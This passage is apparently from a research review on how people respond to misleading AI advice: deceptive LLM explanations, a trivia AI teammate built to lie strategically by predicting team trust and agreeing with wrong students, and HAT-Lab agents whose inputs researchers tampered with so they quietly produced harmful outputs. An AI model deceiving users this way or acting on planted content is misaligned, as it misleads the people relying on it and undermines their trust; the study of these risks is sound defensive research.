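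The questions and the timing also partly explain the very high rates of persuasion. Participants had no personal stake in helium balloons, and they gave their new answer straight after the chat. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after their political conversations, the AI's average effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading matters less when people act on advice immediately.

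Five chats are also a small sample of how people use a chatbot, and in the first experiment they lasted little more than a minute each on average. A regular user might notice a pattern that a student misses in one session, or might become so used to relying on the chatbot that a few errors hardly matter. Feedback is also rarely as clear in real life as it was in the experiments. A person who follows bad career advice may not find out for years, and may then blame something else, such as the economy.

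Newer models have replaced GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, and some may refuse to follow an instruction to mislead people. Costello and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories, although GPT-4o had done so readily. Refusal would protect people from someone who simply instructs a model to mislead, but not from a model that is mistaken itself. A newer model that followed the instruction would probably still be persuasive. In another experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6, which came out after GPT-5, persuaded people to give more to charity than professional canvassers did.

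None of the four experiments measured whether an adviser regained influence once its advice improved. In the first two, an adviser that had always been wrong sometimes defended the right answer in the fifth chat, but the session ended there. No adviser became reliable after being wrong throughout. A few more chats with an adviser that had started giving good advice would have shown whether its influence returned as slowly as the stakes did in the betting game.

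## Explanations written to mislead

The adviser in the experiments by Jones and colleagues persuaded far more people in conversation than with a one-line hint, so much of its influence probably came from the reasons it gave. Many AI systems give reasons in a few sentences beside the answer, without a conversation.

A misleading explanation gives people reasons to believe a false claim, and some of those reasons can be true. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a chatbot arguing that vaccine production is the leading cause of climate change. The chatbot names two processes that manufacturers really use, although no evidence links either to significant emissions. A reader who looked up the processes would find that they exist, and might take that as confirmation of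 the claim.

An explanation can also make an answer look as if somebody has checked it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions and answers from a fictional AI called Theta. On a seven-point scale, people rated the justification for wrong answers at 2.81 without an explanation and 5.51 with one, almost the same as for right answers with an explanation (5.52). With explanations, agreement with the wrong answers rose only from 78% to 83%, but the share of people likely to ask a follow-up question fell from 65% to 28%. The explanations may therefore have reduced checking more than they changed people's answers.

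### False explanations of headlines and trivia

Danry and colleagues tested how much a false explanation adds to the effect of a wrong verdict. About 1,200 people in the United States each judged 20 statements, some true and some false, on a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI then called each statement true or false, and participants could revise their rating. About half of the AI's verdicts were wrong, and participants learned only afterwards that some of the feedback was deceptive.

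An earlier version, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), gives the group sizes. Of the 589 people who judged news headlines, 289 saw only the verdict and 300 also saw an explanation. For the 610 who judged trivia, the numbers were 299 and 311. GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, wrote both the honest and the deceptive explanations, and the researchers selected the better ones.

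The published regression implies these average ratings after the feedback:

| Statement | AI's verdict | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| False headline | Right | 1.68 | 1.61 |
| False headline | Wrong | 2.39 | 2.64 |
| True headline | Right | 3.62 | 3.77 |
| True headline | Wrong | 2.61 | 2.36 |
| False trivia | Right | 2.29 | 2.27 |
| False trivia | Wrong | 3.48 | 3.47 |
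| True trivia | Right | 3.81 | 3.90 |
| True trivia | Wrong | 2.43 | 2.25 |

For headlines, most of the misleading effect came from the wrong verdict, and adding an explanation increased it by about a quarter of a point. People still found true headlines slightly more believable than false ones after seeing wrong verdicts alone, but found the false ones more believable when the wrong verdicts came with explanations.

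The extra fall in belief for true headlines was about 0.25 points, the sum of several terms in Danry and colleagues' regression. They report it as 0.72 points, but that is a single term.

Explanations made no clear difference for trivia, where a wrong verdict from the AI was enough on its own to make false statements more believable than true ones. People may have had less knowledge of their own to check the verdict against. The trivia answer key may also contain a mistake. One published example treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true and labels an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange. The mistake may be only in the published example. If it was also in the answer key, some participants who accepted "deceptive" feedback were right to do so.

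The researchers conclude that deceptive explanations of headlines persuade people more than honest ones. After a deceptive explanation, people moved their ratings by an average of 0.94 points for true headlines and 0.68 for false ones, compared with 0.54 and 0.39 after an honest explanation. The researchers suggest that false explanations may be more novel or emotional.

A simpler reason to expect this difference is that an honest explanation often agrees with what the person already thinks, which leaves little to change. If someone rates a false headline at 2, an honest explanation can lower the rating by only one point, while a deceptive one can raise it by three. The comparison therefore doesn't show that people find deceptive reasoning more convincing in itself. It also wasn't part of the preregistered plan.

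### When the reasons don't support the verdict

An explanation justifies a verdict only if its claims are true and the verdict follows from them. An explanation of a wrong verdict must fail at least one of these tests. Danry and colleagues called an explanation logically valid if its truth would guarantee that the verdict was true, and logically invalid otherwise.

Invalid deceptive explanations were less effective than valid ones at making people believe false headlines. Average belief, estimated from the regression, was about 2.35 after an invalid explanation and 2.58 after a valid one. It was 2.39 after a wrong verdict with no explanation, so the invalid reasons seem to have added almost nothing. People still followed the verdict to some extent.

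This protection was partial. Validity made no clear difference for trivia, or when the AI argued against true headlines. Readers also cannot catch a valid argument that starts from a false claim by checking its logic, because they need to know that the claim is false.

The evidence for the protection is also limited. Each headline had only one deceptive explanation, so the researchers compared valid explanations of some headlines with invalid explanations of others, and those headlines may have differed in how believable they were. MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) recommends teaching people to reason logically, but the experiment did not test any training.

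Kim and colleagues found something similar with contradictions. Three of their 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, along with populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People relied less on wrong answers with contradictory explanations than on wrong answers with consistent explanations or no explanation. But these contradictions had arisen naturally, and someone trying to mislead people could remove them.

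Links to sources helped too. When an answer came without an explanation, links reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78% to 68%, even though people clicked on them only 28% of the time. When it came with one, agreement fell less, from 83% to 77%.

Another option is to have the AI argue against its own answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this with difficult science and mathematics problems. Participants accepted 54% of wrong answers when given no explanation, 58% when given an argument for the answer, and 47% when given arguments for and against it. Each group had only 25 people, who each judged four wrong answers, so these differences could easily be due to chance. Opposing arguments also made no clear difference to the people described earlier who rated model answers.

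The one-sided explanations had a benefit as well, since acceptance of right answers rose from 60% to 74%.

### Feeling well informed

Danry and colleagues asked participants how much they knew about the topic of each headline. When the AI was honest, participants who said they knew more believed false headlines less. Deceptive explanations weakened this link, and the researchers suggest that self-described experts may even be more susceptible to them.

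The regression supports the milder conclusion that feeling informed protected people much less when they saw a deceptive explanation, but did not make them more gullible overall. With an honest verdict and no explanation, people one standard deviation higher in self-rated knowledge believed false headlines 0.11 points less. With a deceptive explanation, the difference was only about 0.05 points. Participants rated their knowledge after seeing the feedback, so a persuasive explanation may have made some of them feel better informed.

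Scores on a short test of resisting intuitive but wrong answers did not predict who would withstand the deceptive feedback either. People who trusted AI more were more easily swayed by wrong verdicts, and adding an explanation did not noticeably change this.

Experience with AI may protect people from some misleading explanations but not others. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people without AI experience switched to the AI's wrong suggestion 73% of the time when it came with a text explanation, compared with 37% for experienced users. But bar charts misled the experienced users 59% of the time.

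### Trust in persuasive wrong answers

*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) measured trust in explanations written to be persuasive, whereas the headline experiment measured belief in the statements. The 205 participants, recruited from a US university and an online work platform, each saw 40 multiple-choice questions with an AI's answer and a short explanation. The AI was right on 10 questions and wrong on 30, in random order. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and gave a reason.

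A language model wrote the explanations, which varied in their reasoning, evidence, tone and layout. The researchers then compared

Trust gap = average trust when the AI was wrong − average trust when it was right.

A gap of zero would mean that people trusted wrong and right answers equally.

In about 65% of their ratings, participants said they had relied on the explanation. In those cases, trust averaged 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. When participants said they had relied on their own knowledge, the averages were 4.47 and 5.76.

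The abstract describes trust in the two kinds of explanation as nearly identical, but this holds only when people said they relied on the explanation. Across all ratings, trust was about 0.37 points lower when the AI was wrong. Counting only the cases where people gave that reason also excludes many of those most likely to notice an error, since someone who knows the right answer will probably cite their own knowledge.

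The study measured how much people trusted wrong answers that came with persuasive explanations. It cannot show how much of that trust the explanations produced, because nobody saw a wrong answer without an explanation. Participants also did not have to choose an answer, so the study did not measure reliance.

### Expert tone and difficult subjects

The false explanations people trusted most tended to resemble neutral expert writing, with citations or statistics and reasoning suited to the subject. Flattering or emotional explanations generally did worse. In the conversations studied by Jones and colleagues, however, flattery was linked to success, which may be because praise seems more natural in a chat than in a written justification.

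The ranking of particular styles is less reliable. The researchers used 126 combinations, so each received only about 45 ratings for wrong answers on average. Some of the highest and lowest scores were probably due to chance.

Difficulty made a large difference. On easy questions, trust averaged 3.69 for wrong answers and 4.98 for right ones. On hard questions, people trusted the wrong answers slightly more, at 4.73 against 4.53. The subject mattered as well:

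| Subject | Trust when AI was wrong | Trust when AI was right |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 4.68 | 4.76 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 |

Fan and colleagues argue that false explanations work best in fact-based subjects, where an authoritative style seems appropriate. But history is also fact-based, and people were good at distrusting wrong answers there. They may have known more about history than about physiology.

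The questions could also explain some of the higher trust in wrong answers. Kim and colleagues chose questions with surprising answers, and their participants agreed with 78% of wrong answers and 67% of right ones even when Theta gave no explanation. On a hard medical question, the wrong option may likewise have looked more plausible than the right one, even without an explanation.

### Age, education and earlier trust in AI

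Fan and colleagues describe younger people, those with less formal education and those who already trusted AI as the most vulnerable. For age and education, they base this on the trust gap, which is how much less participants trusted wrong answers than right ones. The gap was only 0.14 points among participants aged 18 to 24, compared with 0.57 points among those aged 55 to 64.

The older group did not trust wrong answers less than the youngest group did. It rated them 4.75 on average, compared with 4.49 for the youngest group. The gap between ratings of right and wrong answers was wider among older participants because they trusted right answers much more. Education shows the same pattern. People whose highest qualification was a high school diploma and people with a master's degree rated wrong answers almost the same (4.37 and 4.38), but those with a master's degree rated right answers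 higher. Older and better-educated participants were therefore better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Existing trust in AI did affect ratings of wrong answers, which were 4.80 among people who somewhat trusted AI and 3.86 among those who somewhat distrusted it. The distrustful group also rated right answers lower (4.40 against 5.12), much as sceptical annotators in the emissions experiment rejected more correct labels.

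### After runs of false or correct explanations

Participants saw three false explanations for every correct one, but their trust fell only slightly over the session. It dropped by 0.005 points per question, or about 0.2 points over 40 questions, in a model that allowed for each person's usual level of trust. Their general attitudes to AI also changed little. About 10% moved from "somewhat trust" to "neutral", and about 11% moved the other way.

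Fan and colleagues also found that trust in an explanation barely depended on whether the previous one had been false or correct (a difference of 0.01 points). They describe this as trust resetting at the task level. People judged each explanation mostly on its own merits. The paper doesn't mention telling participants the correct answers, and in the earlier experiments errors also had little effect when no feedback confirmed them.

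Trust in the next explanation fell as runs of detected false explanations grew longer (a correlation of −0.276) and rose as runs of correct explanations grew longer (+0.320). A correlation of −1 or +1 is a perfect relationship, and 0 is none. Average trust fell from 4.1 after one detected false explanation to about 2 after ten in a row, and rose from 4.2 after one correct explanation to above 5.8 after ten in a row. The researchers conclude that repeated deception erodes trust and that good explanations restore it.

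The correlations suggest recovery but don't prove it, because "detected" meant only that the participant had given a rating of 1 to 3. Someone who rates nearly everything 2 produces long runs of detected false explanations, each followed by another 2. Someone who usually gives a 6 has only short runs, mostly followed by a 6. When the researchers pool these two people, trust appears to fall as runs get longer, even though neither person's trust has changed.

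The long runs of correct explanations in the results are also implausible. Each participant saw only ten correct explanations among 40 in random order, so all ten would appear in a row about once in 27 million sessions. The runs must have consisted of something else, most likely explanations that participants had rated 5 to 7, whether or not they were correct. If so, the positive correlation mainly shows that people who had been giving high ratings continued to do so.

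Some participants may still have grown wary after noticing several errors and later regained trust. To show this, researchers would have to give people a series of false explanations followed by a series of correct ones, and compare each person's trust before, during and after. The betting game came closer to that design, and the amounts its players bet hardly recovered.

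## Trivia teams with AI teammates that lie or err

In the experiments so far, each person dealt with misleading advice alone. A team may do better, because one member can recognise an error that the others would accept, or worse, if one member defers to the AI and the others follow. Two experiments tested teams with trivia games. *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) gave students an AI teammate that was helpful at first and later began to lie. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) gave experienced players AI teammates that were not designed to mislead but were often wrong.

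### Ten helpful rounds, then fifteen with lies

Musaffar and colleagues recruited 75 university students, who played 25 rounds in teams of three. In each round, the team chose an easy, medium or hard question, and each student answered it alone before seeing the AI's answer. The students then discussed the question in a text chat, and each divided influence points among the AI and the three students, including themselves. The team scored the points it had given to whoever was right, and everyone then saw the correct answer.

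For the first ten rounds, the AI was right 75% of the time. From round 11, it could choose between a right and a wrong answer. It had learned to predict how a team would divide its points, and it used those predictions to lie when it would do the most harm. It also gave right answers, because lying every time would have lost the team's trust. When it lied, it tried to agree with a student who was already wrong. The researchers had told the students only that they would have to form their own opinion of the AI.

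A chat log in the paper shows how easily the AI's answer could sway a team. In round 4, before the AI began to lie, two students had answered Berkshire, while the third student and the AI had answered Hertfordshire. One of the Berkshire students admitted having no idea and switched "only because AI" had chosen Hertfordshire. The other, who had been torn between the two counties, then leaned towards Hertfordshire too. Following the AI was sensible, since it had been right in all three earlier rounds, but its later lies took advantage of the same willingness to follow it.

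### What the lies cost

Two versions of the deceitful AI predicted the students' trust in different ways. One used a form of the Beta model described earlier, and the other used a model trained on the choices of previous players. Teams scored lower in the last 15 rounds than in the first ten under both versions, but the drop was statistically significant only for the 13 teams that faced the trained model (*p* < 0.01), not for the 12 that faced the Beta model (*p* = 0.12). Scores under attack were also significantly lower with the trained model than with the Beta model (*p* < 0.05).

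No team kept an honest AI for all 25 rounds, so tiredness might explain some of the fall. Harder questions probably did not contribute. In a breakdown of 375 rounds, teams chose almost the same mix of difficulty before and after the AI began lying. Average accuracy, apparently of the students' own answers, was about 42% before and 45% after.

The drop in scores combines two losses. Let *w* be the share of points that a team gives the AI, *a* the AI's accuracy, and *h* the share of the remaining points that goes to students who are right. Then

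Share of points scored = *wa* + (1 − *w*)*h*.

A hypothetical team puts 30% of its points on the AI's suggestions and places 45% of the rest correctly. It scores 54% of the available points when the AI is right 75% of the time, but 39% when the AI is right only 25% of the time. If the team immediately recognized that the AI had become unreliable and ignored it, it would score 45%, still 9 percentage points less than with the accurate AI. Only the other 6 points of the 15-point drop come from following the AI's bad suggestions.

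The experiment shows that teams did worse with a lying AI than with a helpful one. It doesn't show that they did worse than they would have with no AI, which would be more worrying.

### Whether distrust came too late

Teams gave fewer points to the AI's answers as its failures accumulated. The trend was weak with the Beta model and much clearer with the trained one (*p* < 0.001). These points include any given to students who had chosen the same answer as the AI, so they don't purely measure trust in the AI. Musaffar and colleagues conclude that people learn to distrust an unreliable AI only after it has done significant harm.

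Some of that delay was unavoidable. After ten rounds, the students had good evidence that the AI knew more than they did. An honest AI with 75% accuracy is wrong in one round out of four, so the first few lies would have looked like ordinary errors.

Suppose a team must decide whether its AI is still right 75% of the time or has switched to being right only 25% of the time. A wrong answer is three times as likely if the AI has switched, so each one triples the odds of a switch, and each right answer divides those odds by three. If the team initially puts the chance of a switch at 1%, it needs to see five more wrong answers than right ones before a switch becomes the more likely explanation. With an AI that is right 25% of the time, that takes ten rounds on average, or about six if the team started at 10%. By this reckoning, even a team that weighed the evidence perfectly could have trusted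 a misleading AI for much of the game, because it had no reason to expect one.

The students also made themselves easier to mislead by choosing hard questions almost half the time and giving the AI more points on them, even though these were the questions where they were least able to check it. Musaffar and colleagues suggest that an error on an easy question greatly reduces trust in an AI, which would give a deceitful AI another reason to lie only on hard ones.

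Students adjusted their views of one another much less than their views of the AI. The points they gave to the best and worst players' answers changed only slightly over the game. Perhaps the players were too similar in ability to tell apart, or people are slower to judge each other than a machine. The AI may also have damaged good players' reputations by agreeing with them when they were wrong.

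The researchers then gave records of the games to four language models and asked them to divide up the points. Unlike the students, the models were warned that a teammate might be giving wrong answers on purpose. DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better than the students and the other three slightly worse. All four scored less once the lies began, though some of that loss was inevitable, as it was for the students, because the AI teammate was giving fewer good answers. One model did noticeably better when it could read the students' chat, so the chat must have contained clues to who was right that the track record did not.

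The abstract of the study's later conference version, also called *Learning to Lie*, reports that the psychological model was almost as good as the trained one at predicting how people judged their teammates. But both models needed data after each round on who had been right. Musaffar and colleagues doubt that the attack would work well in most real settings, where that information arrives late or never. A lack of feedback would also hamper the AI's victims, as it did people who talked with an always-wrong adviser.

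### Muting an AI before it answers

In the experiment by Gor and colleagues, nobody told the AI teammates to lie. The 23 players were experienced at quizbowl, an academic trivia contest, and several had appeared on national game shows. They formed nine teams and played 24 games across two tournaments. Their teammates were 16 AI agents that competitors had built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agents' accuracy ranged from 30% to 80%. Before each game, each team picked two agents, which it knew only by nicknames such as "Magicarp".

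Human players had to decide whether to mute an AI agent and whether to adopt its suggestions. Each cycle began with a tossup, a question read aloud with the hardest clues first. Any player, human or AI, could interrupt with an answer. A right answer earned 10 points, and a wrong interruption lost the team 5 and shut it out of the question. Agents answered without consulting anyone, so humans could stop one only by muting it in advance, which kept it from answering tossups for the rest of the game. The team that won the tossup then got a three-part bonus question. The humans saw the agents' suggestions for the bonus, even those of muted agents, and decided whether to adopt them.

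One tossup question began by describing a man with a large head and a multi-coloured top hat. An AI agent interrupted to answer "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the agent's team immediately asked to mute it for the rest of the game.

The team's reaction looks like algorithm aversion, since one glaring error led it to give up on the agent. Whether that was a mistake depends on how the agent would have played afterwards. If an agent is right with probability *q* when it interrupts, it earns an average of

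10*q* − 5(1 − *q*) = 15*q* − 5 points.

An agent that interrupts gains points on average if it is right more than a third of the time. Across the tournaments, 29.4% of the agents' answers to tossups were wrong, compared with 20.0% of the humans' answers, so an interruption by an agent was worth about 5.6 points on average. But an agent that interrupts may take the question from a teammate who would have got it right a few clues later, so muting the agent can make sense even when it is right more often than not.

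The researchers estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more points on tossups by muting agents than they would have by leaving them on, and that teams captured 79% of the gain possible with advance knowledge of how each agent would do. The ninth, a strong team, muted too readily and lost the benefit of good answers. An agent's recent accuracy best predicted whether a team would mute it, and teams muted more on subjects such as music, where the agents were weaker.

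The estimate is limited because nobody can know whether a human would have answered correctly if an agent hadn't interrupted with a wrong answer. It also leaves out the bonus question that teams earned for a correct tossup, which was worth nearly 25 points at their average accuracy.

Only 9% of mutings came at the ideal moment, while 73% came later and 18% came earlier. The early ones came 9.8 questions too soon on average, in a game of 20. Gor and colleagues take the late mutings as a sign of over-reliance, but muting at the ideal moment would require perfect foresight. If an agent makes its first bad mistake on the fifth question, the ideal is to mute it before that question, when the team has no reason to. Most sensible mutings would therefore be somewhat late by this standard. The paper also reports that mutings came 3.4 questions too early on average, which does not fit the other figures.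 Even if every late muting had been only just late, the early ones could have brought the average to no more than 1.8 questions early.

### Suggestions already on the screen

In the bonus phase, the players first agreed on an answer without help. They then saw each agent's answer, confidence score and short explanation, and could keep their answer, adopt an agent's or think of another. One question was which element is midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. The players said nitrogen, which is right. One agent reasoned correctly but made an arithmetic error and proposed carbon with 93% confidence. The other proposed nitrogen with 87% confidence, and the team kept its answer.

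The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and their final answers 81.7%. An agent picked at random would have been right 59.4% of the time, and someone who always knew which of the two agents to believe would have been right 77.6% of the time. People and AI together therefore did better than either alone.

Gor and colleagues report that AI suggestions misled teams 1.7% of the time and that teams missed 3.9% of the opportunities for help. The first figure is a share of right first answers. The second is a share of the cases in which the team was wrong at first and at least one agent had the right answer. Both averages hide large differences:

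| Situation | Cases | Error | Rate | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team right at first | 666 | Switched to a wrong AI answer | 1.7% | 11 |
| Team right, neither agent agreed with it | 62 | Switched to a wrong AI answer | 12.9% | 8 |
| Team wrong, an agent had the right answer | 998 | Missed the help | 3.9% | 39 |
| Same, and team confident | 178 | Missed the help | 16.9% | 30 |
| Same, and team unsure | 820 | Missed the help | 1.1% | 9 |
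| Same, and the other agent agreed with the team | 31 | Missed the help | 64.5% | 20 |

The rates are approximate. The 666 and 998 cases add up to more than the 1,440 bonus decisions that the paper counts in all.

Teams gave up a right answer only 1.7% of the time, partly because they usually had little reason to change their minds. In 604 of the 666 cases, at least one of the two agents agreed with the team's right answer. When neither did, teams gave it up 12.9% of the time. That is still a good result compared with the one-to-one conversations described earlier, in which a persuasive adviser talked many people out of answers they had been almost certain of.

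Most of the missed help came from confident teams. Teams that were unsure or had no answer adopted an agent's answer 96.3% of the time, a habit one team described with the phrase that became the paper's title, "AI, take the wheel". This was a good policy, since the AI was right in 73.4% of those cases. But these teams had no firm opinion to overcome before accepting help, so the overall 3.9% is a poor measure of how well people recognise that they are wrong.

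### When an AI agrees with a wrong answer

Sometimes one agent agreed with a team's wrong answer while the other agent had the right one. This happened in only 31 cases, but teams missed the right answer in 64.5% of them, which accounted for about 20 of the 39 missed opportunities. Teams missed it in 81% of the 21 cases where they had initially been confident, compared with 30% of the ten where they had been unsure.

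Gor and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but the teams were following a good rule. The published breakdown implies at least 183 cases in which one agent supported a team's right answer and the other did not. Across these and the confirmation bias cases, a team that kept its answer whenever exactly one agent supported it would have been right about 86% of the time. A team that ignored the agreeing agent would have lost more right answers than it gained.

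How much agreement is worth depends on how often it occurs for the wrong reason. Let *h* be the chance that the team's first answer is right, *b* the chance that an AI agrees with a right answer, and *f* the chance that it agrees with a wrong one. When the AI agrees, the chance that the team is right is

*hb* / [*hb* + (1 − *h*)*f*].

Suppose a team is right 43% of the time, and an honest AI agrees with 60% of the team's right answers and 10% of its wrong ones. The AI's agreement then raises the chance that the team is right from 43% to 82%. Suppose instead that a deceitful AI agrees with 25% of the team's right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. Its agreement lowers the chance from 43% to 27%. A team that still thinks the AI is honest will become more confident when the AI agrees, although it should become less confident.

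The deceitful AI in the student experiment deliberately produced this kind of false agreement. Unlike the contradictions that the earlier experiments mostly studied, false agreement doesn't prompt people to think again. Two-answer studies can easily miss its effects because the person's answer doesn't change. Quizbowl teams could discover false agreement only because they had a second agent.

### Confidence scores and quoted clues

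The agents' confidence scores were of little use in settling disagreements. Different builders produced the scores in different ways, so 90% from one agent did not mean the same as 90% from another. When a team changed its answer and chose among competing answers mainly by confidence, its final answer was right 52.3% of the time according to the main text and 54.5% according to a fuller breakdown, close to the 50% expected from a coin toss between two answers.

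However, the breakdown implies that this happened only about 11 times, and the teams that did it may have had nothing better to go on. It is weak evidence about the scores, but it does show that experienced players seldom relied on them. When the agents' agreement did not settle the matter, teams used their own knowledge of the subject about three-quarters of the time, and they were right in about 91% of those cases.

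*Can AI and People Play Nice*, an article on this line of research in the University of Maryland magazine Terp, describes AI as far too confident and people as unsure when to trust it. People did better in the bonus rounds than that description suggests, struggling mainly when they were sure but wrong.

Explanations sometimes helped players abandon a wrong answer. In one round, Magicarp agreed with the players' answer at 95% confidence, while the other agent proposed a different answer at 80%. The players read both explanations, and one of them preferred the second agent's because it cited the text of the question. They switched to that agent's answer, which was correct. Gor and colleagues found that teams were 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer when an explanation pointed to specific clues.

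Citing the question was one of the few features of an explanation that both attracted players and indicated a right answer. Players also favored quotation marks and wording that resembled the question, though these were weak signs of accuracy. Showing an understanding of the question was a better sign, but it had little to do with which explanation players chose. So an agent could have persuaded them with well-placed quotations, much as the expert style did in the experiment on persuasive explanations.

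### Getting better at using the AI

The teams improved as the tournaments went on. Errors in the bonus phase fell from 28% to 18%. When the two agents disagreed and one was right, teams picked the right one 27.1% of the time early on and 75.0% later. They also became more likely to use an agent's correct answer, especially on the hardest questions.

Some of this was probably learning about particular agents. Nobody told the players how the agents had performed before, but they tended to pick the better ones for their teams. In the in-person tournament, an agent's popularity correlated with the points it scored on tossups (0.81), though there were only eight agents. One player justified a choice by urging the team to trust one agent and not another, on reputation alone.

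The question themes also changed from round to round, so the later rounds may have suited the teams or the agents better. Each tournament lasted only about two hours, which is too short to show whether players would have become even more discerning over time or started to follow the agents out of habit.

### Why the two groups fared differently

The quizbowl players were experts, but their first answers were right only 42.8% of the time, about the same as the students' apparent accuracy, because their questions were harder. They did, however, have a good sense of what they knew. If we leave out questions to which neither the team nor an agent had the right answer, the published figures imply that teams' first answers were right in 78% of the cases where they were confident and 4% of those where they were unsure. People who can judge their own answers this well know when to defer to an agent.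 The participants in the one-to-one conversations, by contrast, were often confident of wrong answers.

The timing of the discussion may also have mattered. People in both experiments answered before they saw the AI's answer, but the students answered individually and discussed the question only after seeing it, while the quizbowl teams first discussed the question and agreed on an answer. A quizbowl player who knew the answer could therefore persuade teammates before they saw the AI's answer, but a student had to persuade teammates who might already be leaning towards it. Neither experiment varied the timing, so this explanation is a guess.

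The quizbowl teams had two agents, so they could get a second opinion, and the draft let them drop a poor agent before the next game. They could also completely discard a suggestion they doubted. The students had one AI and could not get rid of it. They could choose to give it no points, but an unsure student had good reason to spread points around, and lost every point placed on a wrong answer.

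Feedback cannot explain much of the difference, because both groups quickly learned how well their AI teammates had done, though it may explain why both groups changed their behaviour at all.

The remaining difference is that the quizbowl tournament had no adversary. An honest agent that has been wrong about music will probably be wrong about music again, so players who watch its results can learn when to ignore it. The students' AI built a good track record over ten rounds, but they couldn't use that record to predict what it would do next. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show how much this mattered. To find out, researchers could put one deceitful agent among the honest ones in a quizbowl tournament. Teams could mute it to stop its interruptions, but under the tournament's rules they would still see its suggestions on every bonus question, including suggestions that agreed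 with their mistakes.

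## Work tasks done through a tampered AI agent

Unlike the trivia players, people who delegate a whole task to an AI agent often have no answer of their own to compare with the AI's. In hiring, for example, the agent reads the CVs, ranks the candidates and writes the summary, and the user sees only the finished work. Users are then likely to check whether the job is done, but may never check whether each statement is true. One person interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) read little of what a coding agent did unless the result didn't work.

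An experiment from February 2026 tested how often people notice that someone has tampered with their AI agent. Its 303 participants worked on HAT-Lab (the Human-Agent Trust Laboratory), a platform that the researchers built to make the work realistic. Each participant did three of nine tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, handling email or preparing a report on a patient's depression questionnaire. In every task, the researchers had planted misleading material in something the agent relied on, so that it produced a harmful result while seeming to work normally. For example, one agent overstated the price of a rival taxi service, and another gave a high-risk score to a patient who was not severely depressed.

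Most participants were experienced AI users, and 89% had a university degree. Before they began, 75.3% felt confident they could notice problems with AI, and 75.9% said they often checked its work.

### Noticing a problem and identifying it

Participants perceived the deception in 8.6% of cases and identified it correctly in 2.7%. The researchers counted the deception as perceived if the participant answered "yes" or "unsure" when asked whether anything in the agent's output had seemed unusual or questionable, and as correctly identified if the participant also described how the agent had been manipulated.

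The first measure is generous, because someone who answered "unsure" may have been thinking of a clumsy sentence. The second is strict, because a person can reject a wrong taxi fare without knowing why it is wrong. Neither measure shows whether people would have acted on the agent's work.

Both figures come from participants who saw only a general notice about risks at the start. Across all 303 people, including those who received stronger warnings, the rate of perceiving an attack was 14.1%. The 8.6% seems to be a share of tasks, although the abstract describes it as a share of participants. It matches 47 of the group's 549 tasks, but no whole number of its 183 members gives 8.6%. Another table lists 85 people, or 28% of the total, as having perceived an attack, presumably at least once.

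Every task involved tampering, so the experiment could not measure how often people raise false alarms. *The Illusion of Choice* reports a false-alarm rate for a different set-up, in which people made decisions with an AI system that searched documents for them. Manipulating the system lowered their accuracy by up to 50 percentage points. Even after a disclosure, only 60% of the people who had used the manipulated system recognised the manipulation, and the false-alarm rate was 30%. False alarms were probably rarer in HAT-Lab, where nobody had hinted at manipulation so directly, but they may still account for some of the 8.6%.

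People who had felt confident that they would spot problems were about as likely to notice them as people who had not, with rates between 8% and 9% in both groups.

### When technical expertise helps

Participants with advanced IT or coding skills noticed the deception in 6.8% of tasks, compared with 9.6% for everyone else. The gap was wider on two programming tasks. When the agent recommended a malicious software package, none of the experts noticed, compared with 8.1% of the others. When it misjudged a job applicant's code, 9.1% of the experts and 13.5% of the others noticed.

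The HAT-Lab researchers call this the "Expert's Paradox". They argue that experts use their knowledge to judge the quality of the agent's output, but assume that the agent is working as it should. An expert who is impressed by the result may trust the process even more.

The evidence for a paradox is weak. The overall percentages correspond to 14 of 207 tasks for the experts and 33 of 342 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The percentages for the programming tasks would fit groups of 22 experts and 37 others, in which case the first gap depends on three people. The difference by formal education was clearer. People with a master's degree or doctorate noticed in 4.6% of tasks, compared with 10.7% for those with less education, though the experiment cannot show why.

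Dissanayake and colleagues found the opposite pattern for expertise. Their 36 participants each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks did not catch. Beginners fixed 17% of these defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The beginner and advanced groups had only six and seven members, but the trend makes sense because the defects were in the code itself. In a billing task, for example, the program ignored refunds. A programmer could expose this by entering a charge and an equal refund, then checking whether the balance was zero.

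The expert trivia players could also use what they knew to judge an answer. Expertise may help less when the agent used a bad source or did something wrong that the user couldn't see.

### Which warnings worked

The HAT-Lab researchers compared three warnings. One group received a notice at the start, but only 24% of them said they had seen it. A second group saw a small reminder beside every reply and perceived the deception in 20% of tasks. For a third group, an alert stopped their work when the agent's output was suspicious, and they had to acknowledge it before continuing. They perceived the deception in 25% of tasks and identified it correctly in 17.2%.

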